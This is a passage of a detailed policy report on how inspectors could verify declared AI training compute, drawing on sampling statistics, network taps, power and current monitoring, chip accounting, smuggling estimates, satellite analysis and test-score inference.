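With 1% of the chip-time falsely declared and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Cankaya's working paper gives these figures:

| Checks | Chance of detection if 1% is false | Chance of detection if 0.1% is false |
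|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

As with the missile inspections, the odds of detection depend on the share of records that are false, not on how many there are. But the same share represents more compute in a larger fleet. In the example data center, 1% of the chip-time equals 200 chips running for the full 90 days, or about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the 10²⁵ FLOP that triggers the EU's duty to notify. In a fleet of a million such chips, 1% would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold. Inspectors would need about 930 checks in that fleet to have a 95% chance of catching false records covering 10²⁵ FLOP.

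The most important assumption is that inspectors know the total chip-time. They draw their samples from a list of chips and hours, and the 95% figure applies only to what is on that list.

The inspectors must also choose records at random, after the developer has committed to them. Once the verifier has an entry's hash, the developer can't rewrite that entry. Inspectors must also be able to recognize a false record when they check it. If they recognize only half of the false records they check, the chance of detection with 300 checks drops from 95% to 78%.

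If one honest record in a thousand fails because of a technical fault, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Cankaya worries that a cheater could dismiss a real discovery as a malfunction, and that an agreement could quickly collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating. The two sides would have to test the system beforehand to learn how often it fails, and agree on what happens after a mismatch. Cankaya's paper leaves the details of the follow-up investigation open because they are partly political.

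The formula also leaves a problem that recomputation alone can't solve. Inspectors can repeat the work a developer says it did, but they have nothing to repeat for the hours when it says a chip was idle. They also have to know how much chip-time the declared work needed. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could overstate this to leave room for hidden work, and they regard some forms of the problem as hard to rule out. Inspectors could also look for hidden work by monitoring what leaves the building and measuring the electricity it uses.

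### Watching what leaves

A secretly trained model isn't much use if it can never leave the data center and nobody outside can use it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable between a data center and the outside world. Their device would record hashes of all the traffic. It would also rewrite the technical labels on each packet and change its timing, because either could carry a hidden message. They concede that the taps would not directly prevent hidden work, only the removal of its results.

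*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies a similar idea to the model's outputs. The verifier picks an output at random and challenges the developer to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. The better the prediction, the less unexplained information the output can contain. The developer could redo the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could redo it inside one that the developer controls. The developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the confidential data.

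Such proofs are still slow. Cankaya's working paper cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, on a chip that could run the pass in well under a second. But a verifier that checks only random samples wouldn't need many proofs.

The limit on hidden data doesn't have to be zero. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically keep leaks through radio signals, power lines and other physical channels below a few kilobits per second. The example model has at least 500 billion parameters, which take up 4 trillion bits at one byte each and would take about 127 years to leak at one kilobit per second. Smaller secrets, such as experimental results or a description of a new training method, could leak much faster.

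This assurance differs from confirming a FLOP figure. Inspectors might be able to confirm that no hidden model could have left the building without being able to confirm that the chips did no hidden training. The assurance also lasts only as long as the monitoring. If the host expelled the inspectors, it could remove any models it had trained and stored inside, so a weak verifier would also have to care about what was still on the drives.

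### Measuring the electricity

A meter on a power cable is appealing because its readings don't pass through the developer's chips or software. Every operation also uses energy, so the total energy should limit how much computing took place. But operations use different amounts of energy. On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues measured a range of about 25 to 1 in energy per operation, depending mostly on the number format.

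They then calculated how much hidden computing a power reading might not rule out, assuming the declared work really ran in the declared number format. In the worst case, it was 116% of the chip's capacity. This can exceed 100% because they define capacity using the declared format, and chips can do more operations per second in some other formats. The worst case may not be physically achievable, but their experiments showed at least 41% was. For the example data center, 41% of capacity over 90 days would be roughly 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the entire declared run.

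Combining the meter with recomputation lets inspectors measure how much energy the declared work should have taken. This lowers the worst case from 116% to about 34%, but only if inspectors also know the clock speed at which the chips ran. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays near 100%, and outsiders don't yet have a deployable way to establish it. With further assumptions about what kind of work someone might hide, the worst case falls to 5.9%, or about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example. Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips of one model and give no figure for a whole facility.

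A second study from the same month got much more encouraging results on a different problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used changes over time in the current to a GPU, the type of chip most AI developers use, to try to tell what kind of work it was doing rather than how much. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training or running inference. The measurements came from a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current without cutting into it.

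Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, which in this experiment was idling and inference, so the monitor didn't need any examples of cheating. It raised an alarm when the current didn't fit the model. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes in which the GPU switched between declared inference and hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

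The two results are compatible. A meter may measure the amount of computing poorly but still reliably detect that a GPU is training when its owner says it is only answering questions. This would be valuable at a site declared as inference-only. It would be less useful for the example run, where training is declared and the inspectors want to know whether there was more of it than the developer said. Kimpson's abstract doesn't report a test of that.

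At a rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 20,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many GPUs triggered them together, since a large training run uses thousands at once. This seems workable but would need testing.

Kimpson also found that the monitor depends heavily on the original recording of permitted work. If the recording omits a permitted activity, the problem is obvious. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time. But if the operator was running training during the recording, the monitor could miss later hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work. Inspectors would need an independent way to check what the GPUs were doing during the recording, perhaps by recomputing that work.

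### What exists today

The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers do, partly because nobody can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings for someone else. But the methods for verifying computing power are at very different stages of development.

| Method | What it could show | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing compute estimates | Large, inconsistent misstatements | Regulators could use it now |
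| Cloud companies' records | A ceiling on a customer's compute | Companies already collect much of the data |
| Logging on the chips | Which model was in a chip's memory | Proposed in 2023, not available as of 2025 |
| Exact recomputation of inference | Whether a declared answer came from the declared model | Tested on four types of Nvidia chip |
| Exact recomputation of training | Whether declared steps lead to the saved model | Repeatable training software exists, but the published tests covered only inference |
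| Taps that record hashes | Whether the developer can account for the traffic | Designed, with ordinary taps already on sale |
| Power meters | A loose limit on hidden compute | Measured on one model of chip |
| Current sensors | Training disguised as inference | Tested on recorded GPU current |

Some of the designs may not take long to build. Stock exchanges, telephone companies and armed forces already use network taps, and the Frankfurt exchange has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also includes a plan for a prototype.

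A working prototype wouldn't show whether the system could withstand a government that had years to study it. Cankaya points out that an attacker could build a copy of the whole installation and practice on it in secret. The designs also depend on each other. Recomputation needs a reliable count of the chips and their hours, the taps need guards who can make sure no other cables leave the building, and the current sensors need a trustworthy recording to start from. Nobody has yet combined these designs in one working data center and had a hostile team try to defeat them.

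### What the host has to accept

A verifier without coercive power can't install any of these devices against the host's wishes. It can only tell the host what it would need to see to confirm the declaration. This gives it some influence over a host that wants others to believe its figures or wants the same access to a rival's data centers, but almost none over a host that wants neither.

The verifier is in a particularly weak position to ask for new chips with built-in verification. Only the chip's designer can add such features, the host may not trust that designer, and the chips already in use would remain unmonitored for years. Cankaya's working paper therefore requires equipment that technicians can add to existing data centers within weeks or months. According to the paper, this equipment will probably be politically acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware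 it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

The host also has good reasons to refuse some requests. A rival's inspectors may be there to steal the model, and Cankaya treats this risk as seriously as cheating by the host. The isolated computer room is especially sensitive because it handles model parameters, customer data and training data on machines that the verifier partly controls. Even a few leaked bits could matter. Like the Soviet and American negotiators who agreed to cover their warheads, the two sides would have to agree on exactly what information may leave the room before any checks begin.

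A host can easily give inspectors documents, existing billing records and a chip count, which reveals its capacity but not its methods. Coils and power meters are also fairly modest additions, though detailed readings could reveal something about how the host trains its models. Permanent guards and a jointly run computer room are much harder for a host to accept.

Recording hashes may be a sensible early request. Hashes don't reveal what the chips are doing, and they commit the host to a record as the work happens, so the two sides could negotiate later over who may check it and how. As in South Africa, records are most useful if the host was keeping them before anyone asked. However, the host would hold the data behind the hashes. If it expelled the inspectors or deleted the data, the verifier could show that the host had broken its promise to keep the records but could no longer check the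 declared compute.

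## Can inspectors show that no training was left out of the declaration?

Inspectors may confirm everything about the 20,000 declared chips in the running example and still miss another 20,000 in an unlisted building. Finding that building would be enough to prove the declaration incomplete, but to prove it complete, inspectors would have to rule out every other building in the country, plus any chips the state rents abroad. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims".

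Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheater will choose the route the verifier is least likely to detect. The overall chance of detection is therefore roughly that of the weakest check, and excellent monitoring of declared data centers adds little if nobody is looking for undeclared ones. A cheater could also split the work evenly between hidden chips and unexplained hours at a declared site, so that neither half looks large enough to matter. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at about half the overall limit.

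Hidden chips could be inside a data center that inspectors already visit. Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centers against their designs, as inspectors do at nuclear plants, to rule out hidden rooms. For chips anywhere else, the verifier can search for secret data centers or try to account for every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends doing both but relying mainly on chip accounting, because chips come through a narrow supply chain.

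### Balancing the chips

Chip accounting uses the same kind of balance as plutonium accounting:

chips unaccounted for = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips lost or retired − chips counted

Factory output should be the easiest quantity to establish, since few factories make advanced AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists factory inspections as a way to determine how many chips a plant produces. Inspectors would have to check discarded chips as well as finished ones, because a factory could record working chips as defective and ship them secretly.

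Outsiders currently have to estimate China's domestic chip production. IFP, an American think tank, put it at 1–4% of US production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. If US production in a year were equivalent to 10 million H100s, 1–4% would be 100,000 to 400,000. The difference between those two figures would be 15 times the number of chips in the example data center.

A state can easily exaggerate how many chips it has lost or retired. If it had 2 million chips and reported 3% as broken when only 1% were, it could keep 40,000 working chips undeclared. Inspectors could refuse to write off any chip until they had seen it destroyed. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which would check for such false reports.

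Imports are the hardest term to estimate. Sales records show who first bought a chip, but the buyer may not be an AI company and the chip may have moved since. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that High-Flyer, the Chinese trading firm behind the AI developer DeepSeek, had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China that October. Since then, many chips have reached China with no record of the sale there.

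### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One newer chip can count as more than one H100. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's, which implies totals of about 2 million H100-equivalents in China and 22 million worldwide.

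Epoch AI, a research group, made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia later found only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centers. These are mostly allegations, and some of the missing chips may not have reached China.

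Epoch AI then allowed for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power had been detected, with a median of 25%. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method started from the black market inside China. It multiplied the number of dealers by how many chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of 700,000.

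The two results are fairly close, but both depend heavily on guesses about what prosecutors and journalists missed. The dealer method borrows much of its approach from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 builds on the CNAS figure, so these three estimates don't independently confirm one another.

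Trade records help identify smuggling routes but not the total amount smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case alone.

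### What the balance can show

Suppose inspectors tried to draw up a balance for China as of the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Suppose also that 100,000 have broken down or gone out of use, and that inspectors count 1.7 million at declared sites. (Both of these figures are invented.) The result depends almost entirely on the smuggling estimate:

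| H100-equivalents | Low smuggling estimate | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Smuggled in | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Lost or retired | −100,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Counted by inspectors | −1,700,000 | −1,700,000 | −1,700,000 |
| Unaccounted for | −310,000 | 60,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the low case, inspectors would have counted more chips than China is estimated to have, while in the high case a million would be missing from their count. The range is so wide that this balance couldn't detect a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips, or even 200,000.

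A worldwide balance would avoid much of this problem, because smuggling moves chips between countries without changing the total. A verifier with the manufacturers' records could compare the number of chips made with the number inspectors counted across all countries. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers would show up as a gap in Southeast Asia even if nobody knew how they had reached China. But the balance would need cooperation from every country with a significant number of chips, and it would have to be very accurate. A 1% error in a stock of 22 million is 220,000 chips, 11 times the number in the example data center.

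A national balance would also miss training that a company does on chips it rents abroad. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its smuggling estimate because renting them to Chinese customers is generally legal. An agreement would need declarations from cloud companies as well as from the countries that own chips.

Inspectors could track chips made after an agreement begins much more reliably than existing ones, by giving each new chip an identifying number and following it from the factory. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain that if a state has agreed to tag every declared nuclear weapon, finding a single one without a valid tag is direct evidence of a violation. Without tags, the state could claim that the weapon was one of those it had declared. If new AI chips were registered in this way, an unregistered chip would also be evidence of a violation,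 but inspectors would still have to find it.

Inspectors would also need to check that registered chips had not been moved. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspection as effective but too costly to use routinely. Video tours are cheaper, but the owner could stage them or fake the footage with AI. A third method measures how quickly a chip replies to a server in a known place. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request must have come from less than 1,000 km away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

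Old chips have no such history, although inspectors may be able to reconstruct one for many of them. If the balance shows a gap, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the state to explain it, then concentrating inspections on the company or site involved.

### The 98.5% estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to control AI development together and monitor each other's chips. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Kokotajlo's team estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander wrote some of the plan but is not listed as a co-author.

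The method is a version of the worldwide balance. Most AI chips are in data centers that use as much electricity as power plants produce, which makes them hard to hide. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Factories could send new chips only to licensed customers, and both countries would help audit them.

The remaining 1.5% would still be a lot of computing power. Out of 22 million H100-equivalents, it comes to 330,000. At 40% utilization, each would perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so in 100 days they could perform:

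330,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is more than 100 times the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The same chips could complete the 90-day example run in about five and a half days. The stock figure is almost a year old, and 1.5% of today's larger stock would provide more compute.

It is unclear whether governments could trace 98.5% of chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips alone made up 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Even if governments located every other chip, they would still have to find half of the smuggled ones. China might declare many of these if it wanted the agreement to work, and smuggled chips in a giant data center are as visible as any others. But customer records would help least with smuggled chips, because smugglers use front companies to make the records misleading.

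The number of chips that could be hidden also depends on whether a percentage refers to China's chips or the world's. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that it was able to audit at least 98.5% of China's chips, which would leave at most 30,000 hidden out of a stock of 2 million. Kokotajlo's team gives a more detailed estimate as a share of the world's AI computing power. They estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of it without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, assuming that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The top of the range would be about 310,000 chips today, or roughly 15% of China's stock.

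Plan A tolerates a gap of this size because the hidden project would be tiny compared with legal ones. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. Kokotajlo's team expects computing power to drive most AI progress, and it calculates in *Introducing Plan A* that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. This estimate depends on keeping better algorithms from reaching the hidden project. The plan therefore slows algorithm research and lets the number of legal chips grow, since chips can't leak the way ideas can.

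A critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers may discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that restrictions on giant data centers would then achieve little. The critic would restrict what researchers can publish. One reply was that such restrictions might not help between governments, because Washington and Beijing would probably know about the discovery and could hide more chips than any private group. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

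A gap of 0.25% of the world's chips may be tolerable if the danger depends on a project's size relative to its rivals. But if some fixed amount of computing, say 10²⁷ FLOP, is enough to train a dangerous model, then 500,000 hidden chips could reach it in about two months, however many legal chips there are. Kokotajlo's team has some good reasons to emphasize relative size, but a treaty with a fixed compute threshold is based on absolute size. Under such a treaty, tracing 98.5% of the chips would not be enough to show that a declaration was complete.

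### Training across many small sites

A single building with 330,000 H100s would need up to 231 megawatts for the chips alone, so it would be hard to hide from satellites and power companies. But developers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate data centers work on one model over a network. If a cheater put 5,000 chips in each of 66 buildings, the chips in each building would draw only about 3.5 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a data center with 5,000 chips as an example of a site that might join a large distributed run, and concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

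Spreading out does have drawbacks for the cheater. The sites have to exchange large amounts of data, and the chips may spend more time waiting for it. Inspectors also have more chances to find a site. If each of the 66 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁶, or about 97%, chance of finding at least one. If they would have had a 60% chance of finding the single large building, splitting it into 66 sites would make discovery less likely only if the chance per site were below about 1.4%. A chance that low is quite possible if the sites look like ordinary offices or warehouses.

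Inspectors also learn much less from finding one small site than from finding a large one. The state could say that the 5,000 chips belonged to a company that had forgotten to register them. Inspectors would know that the declaration was incomplete, but not whether it was missing 5,000 chips or 330,000.

If an agreement exempted small data centers, a cheater could train across many exempt sites without hiding any of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that distributed training requires. Inspectors could install such limits only at sites they knew about.

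Baker and colleagues say that tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers could still work if training moved to smaller clusters. Both become harder as the clusters shrink. A hundred high-end gaming processors have about the same computing power as 33 H100s, so an agreement covering clusters of that size would also have to monitor consumer hardware. If thousands of consumer devices could train a forbidden model together, chip accounting would fail, and inspectors would have to rely largely on information from the people involved.

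### Asking the people who would know

Baker and colleagues propose using whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work to learn about violations from people. All three take advantage of the large number of people that a large AI project needs. Public contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many who would know about a secret data center, such as builders, guards, maintenance crews, suppliers and accountants.

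Whistleblowers may not be able to report safely by phone or computer, because the government under inspection may be watching those devices. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest sending relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the verifier secures. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something. Employees could read the parts of the declaration that concerned their own work and say whether they were accurate. An employee who knew nothing about a violation might still notice that the declared number of chips was wrong. The verifier could also offer whistleblowers money or asylum.

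A state could leave important people off the list of employees or send impostors. The verifier could compare the list with research papers and social media, and ask people questions that someone in their job should be able to answer. But people who work only at a hidden site might never appear on any list. The verifier may have a better chance of learning about such a site from staff at chip suppliers and construction companies, who also work on declared sites.

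People may accidentally reveal violations in interviews, for example by contradicting one another. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them. In the Plan A scenario, by contrast, governments are very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, partly because they have much better lie detectors.

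Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the host's permission. An international inspectorate would probably have to rely on tips from national agencies, as the IAEA often has. Other countries may find it hard to judge whether those tips are true.

Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three methods as unclear. If 300 people know about a secret data center and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. With an individual chance of 0.1%, it is about 26%. Nobody knows which individual chance is closer to the truth, and the chances aren't independent, because a government would choose loyal people, watch them and tell each one as little as possible. The Soviet biological weapons program had a huge workforce and still stayed largely secret for years.

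The workforce may also shrink as AI systems take over more engineering, though Baker and colleagues expect some managers, builders and maintenance workers will still be needed. They still value these methods because governments could start using them quickly, and because each person who helps falsify a power reading or remove a chip from a registry is another person who might reveal it.

### When a search finds nothing

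A search that finds nothing should increase the verifier's confidence, but how much depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden cluster of at least 20,000 chips. It carries out a search that would have a 60% chance of finding such a cluster and would never raise a false alarm. The search finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cluster exists is now:

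(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 9%

The verifier should now consider the cluster less than half as likely as before, but it hasn't ruled it out. A second search would lower the probability to about 4% if it had a 60% chance of finding a cluster that the first one missed. If it used the same customer records and visited the same kinds of building, it might hardly change the probability.

The 60% is the hardest number to justify. Epoch AI estimated that between 10% and 80% of smuggling had come to light. That share is different from the chance of finding a hidden cluster, but the wide range suggests how uncertain such figures are. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a search that found nothing would lower the 20% suspicion only to 18%, compared with 5% if they had an 80% chance. Two governments that assumed different chances could therefore disagree about whether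 to trust the declaration, even if they agreed on everything the inspectors did.

The chance of finding hidden chips also depends on how many there are and how they are spread out. A search that would almost certainly find 330,000 chips in one building might have little chance of finding 20,000 spread across four. Inspectors would therefore be more accurate if they reported how likely they were to have found a hidden cluster of a given size, rather than calling a declaration complete. They would have to lower that estimate if the state had kept them out of some buildings.

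Baker and colleagues recommend having hostile teams test verification methods before anyone relies on them. For example, a friendly government could hide a few thousand chips on its own territory and see whether inspectors found them. Repeated trials would replace some of the guesswork with a measured success rate, although a determined rival with years to prepare would probably hide its chips better.

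## What can be known about a rival that admits no inspectors?

A country that has signed no agreement can keep every inspector out, but its rivals can still photograph its data centers, follow its purchases, test the models it releases and spy on it. These sources often let outsiders work out an upper limit on how much computing a site could do, but seldom reveal what it actually computed.

### From a photograph to a number of chips

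Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that most have large cooling units around the building or on its roof. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation also help analysts tell them from warehouses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimate how much heat the equipment could remove, and convert the result into chips:

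IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The equipment overhead covers everything in the servers and network besides the AI chips, and Epoch AI often sets it at 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and 700-watt chips could therefore power 100,000,000 ÷ (700 × 1.74), or about 82,000 chips.

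Epoch AI used the method to estimate that seven two-fan cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provide 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100-megawatt site, a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of 59,000 to 115,000 chips.

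Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from estimates of what the owner had bought by the previous quarter. If the real chips do twice as much work per watt as the assumed ones, the compute estimate will be too low by another factor of two.

American sites offer more ways to catch a mistake. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI could compare six sources, which gave figures of 139 to 190 megawatts per building. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An analyst studying a rival's data center may have no permit or company statement that would expose a subtler error.

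Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on the United States and on large data centers, so the sites it misses aren't necessarily hidden. But some sites are hard to assess even when nobody is trying to conceal them. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can each house tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

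### Capacity and use at two Chinese sites

In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI applies the method to a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Analysts judged from small signs that the buildings were operating. These included the colored smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images, water vapor above one building's cooling towers, and cars parked outside another.

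At full 16-bit speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. At 40% utilization, the total would be 2.5 × 10²⁶, four times that of the 20,000-chip example run. The amount of training could be anywhere between zero and the ceiling, because the cooling fans also run when the chips are answering customers' questions.

The images are also infrequent. Epoch AI's published timeline for Horinger has no entry between June 7 and August 18, 2026. About 41,000 H100-equivalents were already running there in June, and they could have completed the example run in 44 of those 72 days. Even daily photographs would have shown only that the fans kept turning, not what the chips were being used for.

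In *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the capacity of another Inner Mongolian site at 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. An upper limit on one building's compute doesn't limit a developer's total unless outsiders also know where else the developer owns or rents chips.

### Heat, electricity, purchases and spies

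Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which infrared cameras can measure. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. An owner could respond by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started operating, but a rival is unlikely to let foreign drones fly over its data centers.

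Electricity records would show how much power a site drew over weeks or months, which a photograph can't. A foreign government would probably need espionage to get them. The same energy can also produce very different numbers of operations, a problem that inspectors with their own meters would face too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* concludes that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. A cheater could also put the data center inside a power plant, where its consumption would be harder to distinguish.

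Purchasing records can give much earlier warning. In September 2026, Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. The site might begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, so a rival would have more than a year's notice. But The Next Web also reported that DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan and that nobody had disclosed the size of the order. A buyer could use shell companies to hide such a purchase, and customs records would miss chips made inside the country.

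Intelligence is the remote source most likely to reveal how a developer used its chips, because an informant or an intercepted message might describe the training run itself. Its error is also the hardest to judge because governments rarely publish the evidence. Their claims about Iraq's aluminum tubes and uranium purchases were wrong. Leaks can provide similar information to the public. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses its computing infrastructure in unusual detail. The detail gives analysts more to check against other evidence, but Liang could be mistaken or exaggerating.

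### Working backward from test scores

If a developer releases its model, outsiders can test it and estimate its training compute from the amount that usually produces such results. The estimate is imprecise because large increases in compute produce small improvements. Suppose a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, close to what early studies of language models found. Doubling the compute then multiplies the error by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a reduction of 3.4%. An analyst who underestimated the error by 10% would overestimate the compute about eightfold.

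Analysts usually can't measure prediction error on the developer's own data, so they rely on benchmark scores, which depend on much besides training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on two models, gives scores for several settings of each one, because a model can do better if it works longer on each answer. At its highest setting, the smaller model, V4-Flash, beat the previous best open-source model on coding and mathematical reasoning, but it still did much worse than the larger V4-Pro on knowledge tests. DeepSeek had expected this because models with more parameters retain more from their initial training. Knowledge tests may therefore be a better guide to training compute than mathematics tests, though still a rough one.

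A high score from a model with little declared compute has at least three possible explanations. The developer may have found more efficient methods, trained the model on a stronger model's answers, or understated the compute. Outsiders can't tell which is true from the score alone, and if a rival keeps its best model secret, they can't test it.

### DeepSeek-V3 and two figures that agree

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows how far outsiders can get with an unusually detailed declaration. DeepSeek said that V3 had 37 billion active parameters and that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-times formula gives:

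6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also declared 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips, a figure that *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research assistants, quotes from the V3 report. An H800 has a 16-bit peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at full speed the chips could have performed:

2,788,000 × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

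The declared training would have used 33% of that, a normal utilization for a language model. The number of chips also fits. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*, and running them all for 2.788 million GPU-hours in total would have taken about 57 days.

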